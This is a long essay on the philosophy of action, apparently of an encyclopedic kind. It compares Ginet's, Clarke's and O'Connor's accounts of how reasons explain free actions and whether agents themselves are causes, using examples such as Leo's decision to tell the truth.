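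### Ginet and the woman who wants her glasses

Carl Ginet responded to Davidson's challenge without accepting that reasons or agents must cause free actions. He set out his theory in a 1989 paper and in *On Action* (1990). He rejected the claim that only determined events can have reason-explanations, and gave an account of these explanations that requires neither determinism nor laws.

Ginet first needed a way to distinguish actions from other events. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that a basic action has an "actish" quality, meaning that it seems to the person as if she is directly making it happen. He denied, however, that agents really cause what they do. Ginet allowed that someone could produce an event with this quality by stimulating a person's brain, even if she had no relevant desire or intention. It is hard to believe that she would then be exercising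 active control, so the quality does not seem to be enough for it.

His account of reasons is more promising. He applied it to the woman who has left her glasses in her sleeping friend's room, and who wants both to get them and to wake him. Suppose again that she goes in for her glasses and not to wake him. According to Ginet, it is true that she went in because of her desire to get her glasses if:

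(a) before she entered the room, she had a desire to get her glasses; and

(b) while entering, she remembers that earlier desire and intends of her entering that it satisfy the desire, or contribute to satisfying it.

In these circumstances, her desire to wake her friend explains her entering if and only if she intends her entering to satisfy, or help satisfy, that desire. She may fully expect to wake him without intending to, since people expect many results of their actions that they don't intend, such as wearing down their shoes on a walk.

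This directly answers Davidson. Ginet distinguishes the woman's two desires by what she intends, not by what causes her to move. He also goes further than Taylor, who said that she had one purpose and not the other but did not say what this consisted in. The intention in condition (b) accompanies the action and need not cause it. O'Connor later used related conditions for decisions that he thought the agent causes.

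Mele and other causal theorists object that a desire could meet Ginet's conditions without helping to cause the action. Suppose the woman remembers wanting her glasses and intends her entering to satisfy that desire, but the desire plays no part in causing her to enter. Her desire to wake her friend, of which she is also fully aware, does cause her to enter. Causal theorists deny that she goes in because she wants her glasses. Ginet stands by his conditions and thinks she acts on the desire for her glasses if she remembers it and intends her entering to satisfy it, whatever else may have caused her to move.

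Hugh McCann also rejects the causal theory, but he does not think that Ginet's conditions are enough, so the dispute is more than each side repeating its view of what acting for a reason requires. He points out that a person can have an intention of this kind and fail to carry it out. We therefore need to know why the woman's entering counts as carrying out her intention, and not just as something that happens while she has it. A causal theorist can say that the intention guides her movements, but Ginet cannot require this.

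Suppose Davidson's poisoner remembers wanting to spare Charles pain and sincerely intends the poisoning to do so. By Ginet's conditions, he acts out of mercy. If he is deceiving himself, Ginet would have to say that the poisoner also has a hidden intention to get Charles out of the way. Even if he does, mercy would still count as one of his reasons, although it may not have motivated him at all.

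Critics also object that condition (b) requires the woman to have an attitude about one of her own desires. She might go in thinking only about her glasses, not about wanting them. Ginet has a reasonable answer, because he gives a simpler condition for explanations that mention a purpose and not an earlier desire. She goes in *in order to* get her glasses if, while going in, she intends by doing so to get them. This doesn't require her to think about her desires. However, the simpler condition covers only her purpose as she acts. To say that she went in because of a desire she already had, we still need something to connect that desire to her action.

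A further objection is that the woman presumably formed the intention itself for a reason, and we can ask what makes it true that she formed it for that reason. If we answer that she had another intention about forming the first, the same question arises about that one, and so on without end. In 2008 Ginet gave an account of decisions that avoids this regress and resembles one of McCann's. When the woman decides to go in, she forms an intention to go in for the sake of getting her glasses. The content of her decision already includes her reason, so she needs no second intention to connect the two.

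Mele objects that people sometimes decide for many reasons, and it is implausible that every one of them enters into what they decide to do. Someone who buys a house after weeks of comparing prices, schools and train times probably does not form an intention that includes them all. In *Because She Wanted To*, Clarke argues that Ginet's defence of his theory does not deal with its main problems. The problem of the idle desire, at least, is as serious for decisions as it is for entering a room. Leo could sincerely decide to tell the truth for the sake of his friend's trust, even though only his fear of the repair shop moved him.

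## 1993 to 2003: Clarke's account, with agent and reasons as joint causes

Randolph Clarke agreed with Davidson that a person acts for a reason only if that reason helps cause the action. If only fear of the repair shop moved Leo to tell the truth, then on Clarke's view he did not do it for the sake of his friend's trust, even if he sincerely believed he did. But Clarke proposed that the agent is also a cause, alongside reasons and other mental events.

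Clarke proposed the account in "Toward a Credible Agent-Causal Account of Free Will" (1993) and returned to it in "Agent Causation and Event Causation in the Production of Free Action" (1996) and in chapter 8 of *Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* (2003). Four anthologies have reprinted the 1993 paper, according to his own list of publications (*Clarke CV*). Timothy O'Connor, who became one of the account's main critics, edited the earliest.

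In his 1993 paper, Clarke identified two problems for agent-causal views. They must explain what it is to act for reasons when one acts freely, and say intelligibly what causation by an agent is. He answered the first by including reasons, or the agent's mental representations of them, among the causes of free actions, and the second by defining agent causation. The two answers are largely independent. Davidson, for example, accepted that reasons must be causes but found causation by an agent unintelligible.

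### What the agent causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites all three works for the requirement that the agent and certain events involving her both cause her free action. The article is good evidence of what Clarke meant, because he wrote the first version in 2000 and later revised it with Justin Capes. The example of Leo comes from the article's description of Clarke's account.

Leo's free action is a decision, so on Clarke's account Leo causes the decision itself. O'Connor would say that Leo causes only the intention he forms in making it. For Clarke, an event is an action because of what causes it. Leo's decision to tell the truth is an action because his reasons caused it in the right way, and it is free partly because he caused it too.

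This description makes it easier to see how one event can have both causes. On Clarke's account, Leo and his recognising a reason both cause the decision, and the recognition does not do so by first making Leo cause it. If the decision were instead Leo's causing an intention, reasons that caused the decision would have to cause his causing of that intention.

### Three laws that connect the agent with her reasons

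If a free action simply happened to have two causes, we would have to ask why both are always present. Clarke's answer is that laws of nature connect them. Jacobs and O’Connor (2012), in *Agent Causation in a Neo-Aristotelian Metaphysics*, who reject his account, list three such laws. They hold whenever a person's capacity to cause her own actions is "live":

1. Whatever action she performs, she causes it.
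2. A reason causes her action only if she causes it.
3. She causes her action only if some corresponding reason also causes it.

Because these are laws of nature and not definitions, Clarke can hold that the two kinds of causation are distinct even though they always occur together in free actions. Leo's causing his decision does not consist in his reasons' causing it. Nothing in the meanings of the words rules out a world with different laws where one occurs without the other.

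The law about what a reason can cause follows from the law that the agent causes whatever she does. A reason cannot cause an action that nobody performs, so if the agent causes every action she performs, she causes every action of hers that a reason causes. The encyclopedia article still includes both points. It says that Leo will make either decision only if he causes it, and that his recognising the reasons for that decision will cause it only if he causes it too. The second point makes explicit that, on this occasion, Leo's reasons cannot produce a decision without him.

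The law that a corresponding reason must join the agent as a cause adds a requirement that the article's description of Leo leaves out. Without this law, Leo could cause a decision to tell the truth while none of his reasons caused anything. Reid thought people often act like this, out of caprice or because no option seems better than another. Clarke's account, as Jacobs and O'Connor state it, does not allow such free actions. It can still allow Reid's example of a man with two hundred equally good shillings. The man has a reason to hand over a shilling, and this reason may cause him to hand over the one he does, although it favours no particular coin.

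All three laws apply only when the agent's capacity is live, because Clarke did not think every action needs an agent cause. He accepted an event-causal theory of action in general and used agent causation only to explain what makes some actions free. Suppose a man addicted to morphine has a craving he cannot resist, so he measures out a dose and takes it. Unlike a shiver, this is something he does, and he does it for a reason. His craving and his belief that the dose will relieve it cause him to act and guide his hands as he measures, which for Clarke is enough for action. If the laws applied to this man, his craving could cause him to take the dose only if he also caused that action himself, and he would have the same power over it that Leo has over his decision.

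Other agent-causal theorists think that a person causes everything she does, freely or not, and that otherwise her actions would be mere movements. Clarke does not need agent causes for unfree actions, but he then faces Davidson's unsolved problem of deviant causation, because the craving must cause the man's action in the right way.

### Leo's decision in numbers

The encyclopedia article says only that each of Leo's possible decisions has some chance of occurring, so we can invent figures to see what the two causes contribute. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that Leo's recognising the reasons to tell the truth will cause him to decide to tell it, and a 0.3 probability that his recognising the reasons to lie will cause him to decide to lie. In both cases, his intention to make up his mind now also helps to cause the decision. For simplicity, these figures leave no chance that he keeps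 hesitating.

Jacobs and O'Connor treat the probability that one event will cause another as the strength of a propensity, an objective tendency to produce a certain outcome on a particular occasion. On this view, these numbers mean that Leo's recognising the reasons to tell the truth has a stronger tendency to cause a decision than his recognising the reasons to lie. They do not measure how confident anyone is about what he will do.

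Leo's reasons to tell the truth can cause a decision only if he causes it too, so the probability that he will cause a decision to tell the truth is at least 0.7. Likewise, the probability that he will cause a decision to lie is at least 0.3. He will make only one decision, so the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1 and must be exactly 0.7 and 0.3.

| Leo's decision | Causes of the decision | Probability |
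|---|---|---|
| To tell the truth | Leo and his reasons to tell the truth | 0.7 |
| To tell the truth | Leo alone, or his reasons alone | 0 |
| To lie | Leo and his reasons to lie | 0.3 |
| To lie | Leo alone, or his reasons alone | 0 |

Suppose Leo decides to tell the truth. His recognition that his friend trusts him is a cause of the decision, so "he told the truth because his friend trusts him" is true in just the way Davidson thought such explanations are true. Leo is also a cause of the decision, and no earlier event determined that he would be. He could instead have caused a decision to lie, even with exactly the same past, and his reasons to lie would then have caused that decision with him.

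Leo adds control over his decision, but he does not make himself more likely to tell the truth. If a thousand people were in exactly his position, we should expect about 700 of them to tell the truth, as would an event-causal libertarian who started from the same figures. According to the encyclopedia article, Leo's control over which decision he makes consists in his causing the decision jointly with the mental events. He has all the control that those events would give him on an event-causal view, and he also exercises a power of his own.

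Because the agent does not disturb the probabilities, Clarke can answer an objection that Derk Pereboom has raised against agent causation. If the laws of physics fix a probability for every movement that people make, and agents are free to cause whatever they like, it would be a wild coincidence if their choices always matched the frequencies we would expect from the laws. Clarke can reply that the match is no coincidence, since the laws that fix the probabilities already include the agent as a cause. But physicists have found no law that includes agents, so Clarke has to suppose that the laws contain more than physics has given us reason to believe.

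Clarke's account also covers decisions for which the agent has several reasons. Suppose the probability of 0.7 divides into 0.5 that Leo's recognising his friend's trust will cause him to decide to tell the truth and 0.2 that his fear of the repair shop will. Leo causes the decision in either case, and which reason he acts on depends on which of these mental events causes it along with him.

This lets Clarke distinguish owning up out of friendship from owning up out of fear, which Reid and Chisholm could not do. But the three laws do not give Leo control over which reason he acts on. They require some corresponding reason to join him in causing the action, but not that he cause one reason rather than the other to do so. Someone who praises Leo for acting out of friendship may want him to have that control.

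### Whether each cause is only part of a cause

Readers of the 2003 book describe the relation between the two causes in ways that seem to conflict. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a free action has a "conjunctive cause" made up of the agent and her having certain reasons, each necessary for the action but not sufficient. It is natural to conclude that each is only part of the cause, but Jacobs and O'Connor report that Clarke says the agent and her reasons are not each partial causes.

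The conflict largely disappears once we separate two meanings of "partial cause." A partial cause may supply only some of what the effect needs, as when two people push a stalled car that neither could move alone. But a cause may also be called partial because it can't operate without another cause, even though it supplies all that the effect needs. Suppose two lamps are wired so that neither comes on without the other, and each is bright enough to expose a whole sheet of film. If either lamp had been missing, the film would have stayed blank, yet each lamp gave all the light the film needed.

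The reviewer's point that each cause is necessary, like the fact about the wiring, concerns what would happen if one of the causes were missing. Clarke's laws support it, because under them Leo's reasons cause nothing unless he causes the decision, and he does not cause it unless some corresponding reason does too. Jacobs and O'Connor's report makes sense as a denial that Leo and his reasons each contribute a share, as the two people pushing do. The encyclopedia article fits this too. It says that Leo causes his decision and that his recognising certain reasons causes it, without assigning either a share.

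The safest statement of the account is that Leo and his recognising a reason each cause the whole decision and that, given the laws of nature, neither does so without the other. The laws do not determine whether each cause is also sufficient in some sense, as each lamp is. Once the agent's capacity is active, the reasons cannot produce the decision alone, which is presumably why the reviewer denies that they are sufficient.

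The wording affects the reason-explanation that Clarke wanted to save. The reviewer complains that if Leo's reasons are necessary but not sufficient, he acted only "partly for reasons". This complaint would be fair if the reasons had caused only part of the decision and left the rest unexplained. It is weaker if they caused the whole decision, but then it is harder to see why the decision needed another cause, a difficulty that critics soon raised.

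### A definition that does not reduce

Clarke also set out in 1993 to say what agent causation is. He suggested that we can give it a non-reductive theoretical definition, as some philosophers do for causation between events.

A theoretical definition explains a term by the part it plays in a theory. Before anyone knew what genes were made of, biologists could define a gene as whatever passes from parents to offspring and produces certain patterns of inherited traits. Similarly, a philosopher might define event causation as the relation between events that fits certain general principles, such as that nothing causes itself and that causes usually affect how likely their effects are. Such a definition is non-reductive if it does not replace causation with something else, such as events of one kind regularly following events of another.

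On this pattern, agent causation might be defined as the relation that holds between a person and an event when the person produces the event, her producing it does not consist in one event's producing another, and the relation obeys the three laws that connect it with causation by reasons. Chisholm had told critics only that everyone who believes in causes has the same difficulty in saying what causing is. A definition like this is more informative because it relates agent causation to reasons, decisions and probabilities.

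It also partly answers Davidson's complaint that when we say an agent caused something, we have no second event to mention and no law to look for. Clarke's account does have laws, but the only other event in it is the agent's recognising her reasons, which he counts as a separate cause from the agent.

A theoretical definition cannot show that anything fits it. Chemists once had a serviceable definition of phlogiston, the substance that burning materials were supposed to give off, but no such substance exists. If nothing has the power Clarke described, his definition specifies only what free agents would have to be like.

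The definition also has to exclude ordinary events and states that might play the agent's part. In 1992, J. David Velleman complained that in the usual causal story of action, reasons cause intentions and intentions cause movements while the person takes no active part. His remedy was another mental state, a desire to act in accordance with reasons, which he proposed does what we ordinarily credit the agent with doing. If agent causation were defined as whatever plays that role, causation by such a desire might qualify, and Clarke's account would become a kind of event-causal theory. So the definition has to say that the cause is the person and not an event or state in her.

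In a 2019 paper, Clarke explained what it takes for causation by a substance to be fundamental. He separated two questions about reduction that can be confused: whether causation reduces to something noncausal, such as regular succession, and whether causation by substances reduces to causation by events. A philosopher could believe that causation is basic and still hold that only events cause anything. So a non-reductive definition of causation does not by itself provide the kind of agent causation that Clarke's account needs.

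Agent causation might not be fundamental even if we cannot translate "Leo caused his decision" into a statement about events. We could probably never list all the ways to pay a debt, yet each payment is nothing more than somebody's handing over coins, signing a cheque, or doing something else of the kind. Philosophers call this realization. In the same way, it may be impossible to define "Leo caused his decision" in terms of events, perhaps because nobody can exclude every case of deviant causation. Each instance of Leo's causing something might still be nothing more than events in him causing it. Clarke holds that agent causation is fundamental only if events do not realize it in this way, and that we cannot find out whether they do by studying what our words mean. We would need reasons from the metaphysics of causation.

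### Why the agent is needed at all

By 2003, Clarke was defending his account only on the condition that determinism would rule out moral responsibility as well as free will, a view called broad incompatibilism. Narrow incompatibilism is the view that determinism would rule out free will but not responsibility. His book examines whether any libertarian theory describes free will adequately, and his answer depends on which of these views is true. Clarke argued that on the narrow view, mental events are all the causes that a free action needs, whereas on the broad view, the agent must be a cause as well.

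Clarke reached this result by asking how much active control an agent has on each theory. He thought this control consists in causation, by the agent or by suitable events involving her, so he rejected noncausal accounts. He also rejected views, such as the one Mele described, that allow chance only in the deliberation before a decision. On those views the agent makes a difference before the free action, and Clarke thought libertarians should want her to make a difference in performing the action itself.

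This leaves the ordinary event-causal view, on which Leo's reasons cause his decision nondeterministically. Some philosophers think he has less control on this view than he would if determinism were true. According to what Clarke called the ensurance argument, someone in a deterministic world has the power to ensure that she decides in line with her judgement about what is best, a power Leo lacks. Clarke replied that this power is control over a decision before one makes it, and that Leo may have as much active control as anyone.

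Another worry is that Leo's decision is a matter of luck if his reasons might not have caused it. Clarke argued that indeterminism reduces control when it comes between what someone tries to do and the result. For example, a marksman is less likely to hit his target if chance may deflect the bullet. Indeterminism that comes before the attempt does not reduce control in this way.

The reviewer challenges this argument with two examples. In the first, you try to telephone for an ambulance to save an injured child, and someone has hidden a device in your phone that has an even chance of destroying it. You are lucky that the phone works. In the second, the device is in your brain and has an even chance of making you decide, against your own judgement, not to call. It stays inactive and you make the call. The reviewer thinks you are just as lucky in the second case and have just as little control,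 although the indeterminism comes before you try to do anything.

The example shows that chance before a decision can reduce control, so Clarke's explanation in terms of where the chance occurs is too simple. But your situation differs from Leo's. If the device had become active, it would have caused your decision in place of your own reasons, whereas Leo's own reasons would have caused a decision to lie in the ordinary way. Clarke can say that chance is harmless when every outcome it leaves open would be a decision that the agent makes for her own reasons. The reviewer could then ask why a person should be responsible for which of her reasons prevails, but that is the general problem of luck, which doesn't involve the device.

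If Clarke is right on these points, Leo has exactly as much positive control on the event-causal view as a compatibilist could give him in a deterministic world. Clarke uses "positive control" to mean what the agent does to bring an action about, as opposed to the mere absence of anything that determines it. If narrow incompatibilism is true, people in a deterministic world can be responsible, so their positive control is enough for responsibility. Leo has the same amount, and he also has open alternatives. Clarke concluded that Leo has everything free will requires.

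Broad incompatibilism leads to the opposite result:

1. People in a deterministic world may have all the positive control that event causes can give, but they are not responsible for what they do.
2. On the event-causal view, Leo differs from them only in that nothing determines his decision.
3. The mere absence of a determining cause cannot make the difference between being responsible and not being responsible.
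4. So on the event-causal view, Leo is not responsible either.
5. A person with free will can be responsible, so free will must involve some further positive power.

Clarke proposed that the further power is the agent's own power to cause her decision. This does not follow from the argument alone, since some other addition might work as well. Robert Kane had tried to supply one without agent causation. He pointed out that a man who strikes a glass tabletop trying to shatter it may be responsible for breaking it, even if it was undetermined whether his blow would succeed, because he did what he was trying to do. Kane suggested that someone in moral conflict makes two efforts at once. Leo would be trying to decide to tell the truth and also trying to decide to lie, so he would succeed at something he was trying to do whichever he decided.

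It is odd for a reasonable person to try to make two decisions that he knows exclude each other. Clarke and Mele raised a more basic difficulty. The man is responsible for breaking the table because he struck it freely. Similarly, Leo's efforts can make his decision free only if they are free themselves, so Kane must explain what makes them free. Kane answered that a person's earlier free choices have shaped his character and so influence his efforts. This cannot explain how the first free choices in anyone's life came to be free.

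Many event-causal libertarians reject Clarke's claim that open alternatives add nothing to responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franklin and Laura Ekstrom hold that the ability to do otherwise increases a person's control and requires indeterminism. Kane likewise says that an undetermined agent has dual control, which she can exercise in either of two ways, whereas someone in a deterministic world can exercise her control in only one.

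Whether this reply works depends on why determinism would rule out responsibility. If the problem is that determinism leaves people only one course of action, then removing it solves the problem, and Clarke is wrong to say that open alternatives make no difference. But a broad incompatibilist may think the problem is that events which began before Leo's birth produce everything he does. On the event-causal view, such events still produce his decision through his reasons, and the only change is that they might have produced a different one. An incompatibilist who thinks this has a reason to want Leo himself among the causes, provided that an agent can be a cause at all, which Clarke had come to doubt by the end of the book.

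## 1995 to 2003: O'Connor's account, with the agent as the only cause

Clarke kept Davidson's account of acting for a reason and added the agent as a further cause, but Timothy O'Connor gave up that account for free actions. In *Agent Causation* (1995) and his book *Persons and Causes* (2000), he argued that a free agent alone produces her intention, and that her reasons can explain why she does so without producing anything. In a review titled *Timothy O'Connor, Persons & Causes*, Buckareff called the book by far the best book-length defence of agent causation to date.

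O'Connor thought event-causal libertarians could not explain how an agent has any choice about which of her reasons takes effect. He proposed that the agent herself produces whichever intention results.

### An action as the causing of an intention

O'Connor started from a general theory of causes, on which objects have causal powers because of their properties. Murray gives an example in *O'Connor's argument for indeterminism*: a stone's mass of 100 kilograms gives it the power to crush an egg, and if someone drops the stone on an egg, the egg must break. Circumstances can prompt such a power by starting a mechanism, as when a driver turns a car's ignition key, or by removing an obstacle, as when air leaves an underwater cylinder and the surrounding water crushes it.

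People have causal powers because of their properties too, but O'Connor thought the properties behind free choice work differently. They enable the person to produce any of a range of intentions, rather than fixing an effect. Her circumstances and state of mind limit that range. Leo can cause himself to intend to tell the truth or to intend to lie. He probably can't cause himself to intend to hit his friend, since nothing about that appeals to him.

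Chisholm and Taylor identified a free action with the first event that the agent causes, whereas O'Connor identified it with the agent's causing of that event. If Leo decides to tell the truth, then on O'Connor's account his decision is his causing himself to have an intention to tell the truth, rather than something he causes. When he goes on to speak, his decision is the first part of a longer action, in which the intention causes the movements of his mouth.

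### Whether anything could determine a free action

O'Connor believed this change gave him an argument for indeterminism, which he published in 1996. The argument concerns causally complex events, which consist of one thing causing another.

1. A free action is a causally complex event, in which an agent causes an intention.
2. The only way to cause a causally complex event is to cause its first part. To make one billiard ball's hitting another cause the second ball to move, we have to bring about the collision.
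3. The first part of a free action is an agent, who is not an event, and only events can be effects.
4. So nothing can cause a free action, and therefore nothing can causally determine one.

O'Connor's argument concerns only triggering causes, which he distinguished from structuring causes, following Fred Dretske. In the case of a doorbell, a triggering cause makes someone press the button. The electrician who installed the bell is in some sense responsible for the fact that pressing the button causes it to ring, but her work is a structuring cause, so O'Connor did not count it as a counterexample.

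Murray objects that the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. In a sense, Leo's parents brought about the first part of his action, since they brought about Leo. O'Connor can answer that Leo's existence is not enough to make him form any particular intention. But lighting a stove is not enough to boil water either, unless there is a pot on it. The difference is that a flame under a pot must boil the water, whereas Leo, in the right circumstances, need not form the intention. Murray finds only one available explanation for this difference, which is that O'Connor has defined the agent's power as one that makes an effect possible without making it necessary, and so has stipulated that free actions are undetermined.

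This criticism seems right, and we can take it further. Even if no event can trigger Leo's causing of his intention, the past and the laws of nature might still leave him only one decision. Suppose it were a law that anyone who cares more about a friend than about money causes herself to intend to tell that friend the truth. No event would trigger her causing of the intention, but determinism could still be true. O'Connor would have to rule out such laws, and the fact that agents are not events is not enough to do that.

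The objection leaves the rest of O'Connor's theory intact. Murray accepts that free actions are undetermined on his view, and a libertarian can still claim that free agents have a power of this kind, though she loses an independent argument for the claim.

The argument also applies to reasons, which matters more for the dispute with Clarke. If nothing can cause Leo's causing of his intention, his reasons cannot cause it either, even nondeterministically. But the argument leaves open whether Leo's reasons could join him in causing the *intention*, which is a simple event and might have two causes. O'Connor ruled this out separately in a 2002 essay, where he wrote that when he acts freely he is "the sole causal factor directly generating" his intention, and contrasted this with Clarke's view.

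### How Leo makes friendship his reason

O'Connor needed another way to say what makes a reason-explanation true. He did not try to say what acting for a reason always consists in. He looked only for conditions that are enough for it and that an agent-causal theorist can accept. Botham, who quotes them in full, defends them in *Agent-Causation Revisited*. If we apply them to Leo, he told the truth in order to satisfy his desire to keep his friend's trust if:

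1. before he acted, he had this desire and believed that telling the truth would satisfy it, or help to;
2. he caused himself to have an intention to tell the truth there and then in order to satisfy this desire;
3. while he spoke, he still had the desire and intended his speaking to satisfy it; and
4. the intention he had while speaking was a direct continuation of the one he had caused, and it kept him speaking until he finished.

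Conditions 1 and 2 are enough to explain Leo's decision, which he makes before he says anything. The other conditions concern his speaking. If he stopped caring about his friend halfway through a sentence and kept talking automatically, he would not have finished the sentence for the sake of his friend's trust. Condition 4 also needs the usual qualification that the intention must sustain his speaking in the right way, and O'Connor has no special solution to deviant causation.

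Leo also wanted to avoid the embarrassment of being exposed by the repair shop, and he knew that telling the truth would spare him this. According to O'Connor, he did not act on that desire if he never caused himself to intend to tell the truth *in order to* avoid the embarrassment. In that case, avoiding it was a result he foresaw and welcomed but did not aim at.

These conditions resemble Ginet's, but they deal with McCann's objection that a person could have the intention Ginet requires and fail to carry it out. O'Connor requires that the intention cause and sustain what the person does. And because Leo causes the intention, he has some control over which reason he acts on, control he did not have under the laws in Clarke's account.

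O'Connor's account may give people more control over their reasons for acting than they really have. Suppose Leo is terrified of the repair shop but would like to think of himself as a loyal friend. If he can make friendship his reason just by forming an intention that mentions it, then people can always avoid acting from a shabby motive when a better one favours the same action. O'Connor can reply that intending something takes more than reciting a sentence to oneself, and that Leo may be wrong about what he intends. This is plausible, but we then need some way other than Leo's sincere thoughts to tell what he intends. An obvious way is to ask which desire moved him, but O'Connor hoped to avoid relying on that.

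### Deciding without thinking about one's desires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Richard Feldman and Andrei Buckareff (2003) with the objection that O'Connor's conditions include something that acting on a desire does not require. O'Connor's account has the same problem as Ginet's, because Leo can act on his desire to keep his friend's trust while thinking only about his friend.

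O'Connor could answer this by changing condition 2 so that Leo's intention has to mention what he wants, his friend's trust, rather than his wanting it. According to the encyclopedia article, even this may require too much, for the reason Mele gave against similar accounts. After thinking all night, Leo might decide to tell the truth for a dozen reasons, including his friend's kindness to him last winter and an earlier lie that ended badly, and it is hard to believe that his intention mentions all of them.

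O'Connor claimed only that his conditions are sufficient for acting on a desire, so examples like these do not refute him, even if Leo made his decision for a reason without meeting those conditions.

But they do suggest that he has explained only some of the cases. Suppose Leo acts on all twelve reasons, but only two of them enter into the content of his intention. Something other than that content must make it true that he acts on the other ten. Clarke can say that all twelve helped to cause the decision. O'Connor needs a different answer, and if it works for the ten, it may well work for the two. We would then have less reason to think that the content of an intention connects a person's reasons with her decision.

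### A desire that has no effect

Feldman and Buckareff also argued that O'Connor's conditions are not enough. In Botham's version of their example, a man named Sam wants fresh air and also wants to get a bug out of the room. A neuroscientist has made sure that his desire for fresh air cannot affect what he sets out to do, without removing or altering it. His desire to get rid of the bug works normally. Sam still causes himself to intend to open the window in order to satisfy his desire for fresh air, and then opens it.

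Sam meets all of O'Connor's conditions, but Feldman and Buckareff deny that he opened the window because he wanted fresh air, since this desire caused nothing. Clarke made much the same criticism in 2003.

Botham replies that Feldman and Buckareff have given no argument. Their only reason for saying that the desire does not explain Sam's action is that it did not help cause the action, and O'Connor denies that a desire must help cause an action to explain it. They expected this reply. They granted that Sam opened the window in order to satisfy his desire for fresh air, but thought this describes only what he had in mind, not what explains his action.

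According to Botham, aiming at something is more than having it in mind. Sam, who opens the window to get some fresh air, may also want a better view of the mountains and know that opening the window will give him one, without opening it for the view. Botham imagines a friend telling Sam that his desire for fresh air had no effect on him. Sam answers that this doesn't matter, because he meant to get some fresh air by opening the window, and he did.

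Sam's answer is convincing about what he was trying to do, but less convincing about why. Feldman and Buckareff could add that if Sam's desire for fresh air had no influence on him, it made him no more likely to aim at fresh air than at letting in street noise. It would then be a coincidence that he aimed at something he wanted. When we say that people do things because of what they want, we usually mean that this is not a coincidence. O'Connor might respond that Sam was aware of his desire and formed his intention with it in mind. But if Sam's awareness of the desire influenced him, then the desire probably influenced him too, by making him aware of it, and the neuroscientist has failed to block the desire's influence.

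As a fallback, Botham would add a fifth condition, that the desire contributes causally to the agent's causing of the intention without producing it. The desire could contribute by being necessary, for example if the laws of nature implied that Sam would not have caused this intention without wanting fresh air. A desire that the neuroscientist has blocked contributes nothing, so the example would no longer meet the conditions. Botham considers this addition faithful to O'Connor, who later said that his 1995 paper had given reasons a "very attenuated role" as necessary conditions.

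Being necessary for an intention is not enough to make something a reason for it, since Sam could not have formed any intention without oxygen in his blood. Botham can reply that the content of Sam's intention shows which of the many necessary conditions was his reason. Combining the two requirements is sensible, but anyone who does so because of Feldman and Buckareff's example concedes a good deal to Davidson, since a desire would then explain a free action only if it also played some causal role in it.

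### Lightning, drought and a brush fire

Clarke's other objection, which the encyclopedia article sets out, concerns how we explain why one thing caused another. Suppose a flash of lightning causes a brush fire after a long drought. If the brush had not been dry, the flash would not have caused a fire, or would at least have been less likely to. We can therefore explain why the flash caused the fire by saying that the brush was dry.

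This explanation is true only if the dryness of the brush helped cause the flash, the fire, or the flash's causing the fire. Its truth doesn't depend on whether the fire has some special feature. O'Connor's account of reason-explanation differs on both points. On his account, Leo's desire can explain why Leo caused an intention even if the desire did not cause any part of what happened, provided that the intention has the right content.

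| | The fire | Leo's decision, on O'Connor's account |
|---|---|---|
| What we want to explain | The flash causes a fire | Leo causes an intention to tell the truth |
| What we cite to explain it | The brush was dry | Leo wanted to keep his friend's trust |
| What connects the two | The dryness helped to cause the fire | The intention is to satisfy that desire |

Suppose the fire burned a pattern into the hillside that spelled the word "drought". The pattern would not make the drought the reason why the lightning started a fire, because a feature of the fire cannot make up for a missing causal connection. If someone had soaked the brush in petrol, so that it would have burned just as readily after a wet spring, the drought might explain nothing, whatever the pattern spelled.

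O'Connor can reply that a fire has no purpose. Leo's intention results from his decision, but it also directs what he says to his friend. When we ask what Leo told the truth *for*, we are asking what he was aiming at, and we find the answer in the content of his intention. We never ask this about lightning. The encyclopedia article says that we find nothing like O'Connor's account in any other kind of causally complex event, but the other kinds don't involve purposes, so this is weak evidence against an account of purposes. Human action seems to be a fair exception for explanations of what someone was aiming at.

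But O'Connor set out to explain actions by citing a desire that the agent *already had*. Leo could aim to keep his friend's trust even if he had never thought about it, or wanted it, until the moment he decided. Once we know his aim from his intention, it is unclear what his earlier desire adds to the explanation, unless it helped to bring the intention about. Clarke's comparison is fair in this respect, because the desire, like the dryness of the brush, is a state that was there beforehand. O'Connor's conditions can explain what Leo told the truth for, but they do not seem to explain how his earlier desire led him to tell it.

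Buckareff's review raises a related problem for O'Connor, who held that people exercise agent causation only when they act freely and that events cause their other actions. Suppose Leo absent-mindedly reaches for his coffee because he wants some, and this is one of those other actions. Then his desire causes him to reach. But when he freely decides to tell the truth because he wants to keep his friend's trust, his desire does not produce his decision on O'Connor's account. Yet "because he wants" seems to mean the same thing in both cases. Buckareff asks why desires should play no causal role in free actions if events can cause other actions. O'Connor's argument about causally complex events would explain why Leo's desire cannot trigger his decision, but not why it cannot help cause his intention. Clarke can explain both actions in the same way.

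O'Connor can also reply by accepting the comparison with the drought. The drought dried the brush so that a flash would start a fire, much as the electrician wired the house so that a press of the button would ring the bell, but it did not trigger the lightning. Leo's desires might likewise prepare him to cause certain intentions without triggering his causing of any of them. O'Connor's argument allows this because it concerns only triggering causes.

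He had already moved in this direction in *Persons and Causes*, where he conceded that we can understand ordinary human choices "only by ascribing a causal role to their reasons". He also suggested that reasons affect how strongly a person tends to cause each intention. Yet he said that his four conditions were enough for a desire to explain an action. Botham calls this an oversight, since the conditions give the desire no causal role.

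## From 2000: whether Clarke's two causes fit together

Once O'Connor had conceded that reasons have some causal role in ordinary choices, he and Clarke wanted much the same kind of account, in which the agent controls her decision and her reasons help explain it. In "Reasons Explanation and Agent Control" (2004), O'Connor and J. R. Churchill argued that Clarke had not provided one. Jacobs and O'Connor later restated the critique briefly, accepting that Clarke's account includes both the agent and her reasons but objecting that it does not connect them.

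### Why a law should tie the two causes together

Clarke proposed that laws of nature link the agent and her reasons, so that neither causes a free action without the other. Jacobs and O'Connor find it mysterious that two separate causes should be linked in this way, unless something further explains it.

If two lamps always come on together, their being wired to the same switch would explain why. Without such wiring, we would still want an explanation, and it would not help much to be told that their coming on together is a law. Leo's causing his decision does not consist in his reasons' causing it, so we can likewise ask what explains why the two occur together.

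How much this matters depends on what laws are. David Lewis thought that the laws of nature are the generalisations that sum up everything that happens with the best combination of simplicity and explanatory power. Such a law describes a pattern, and nothing further has to underlie it. Clarke might therefore say that agents and reasons simply do cause free actions together. But on Lewis's view causation also reduces to patterns. One event causes another, roughly, if the second would not have happened without the first. Jacobs and O'Connor point out that irreducible causation by an agent makes no sense on such a view, so Clarke cannot rely on Lewis's view.

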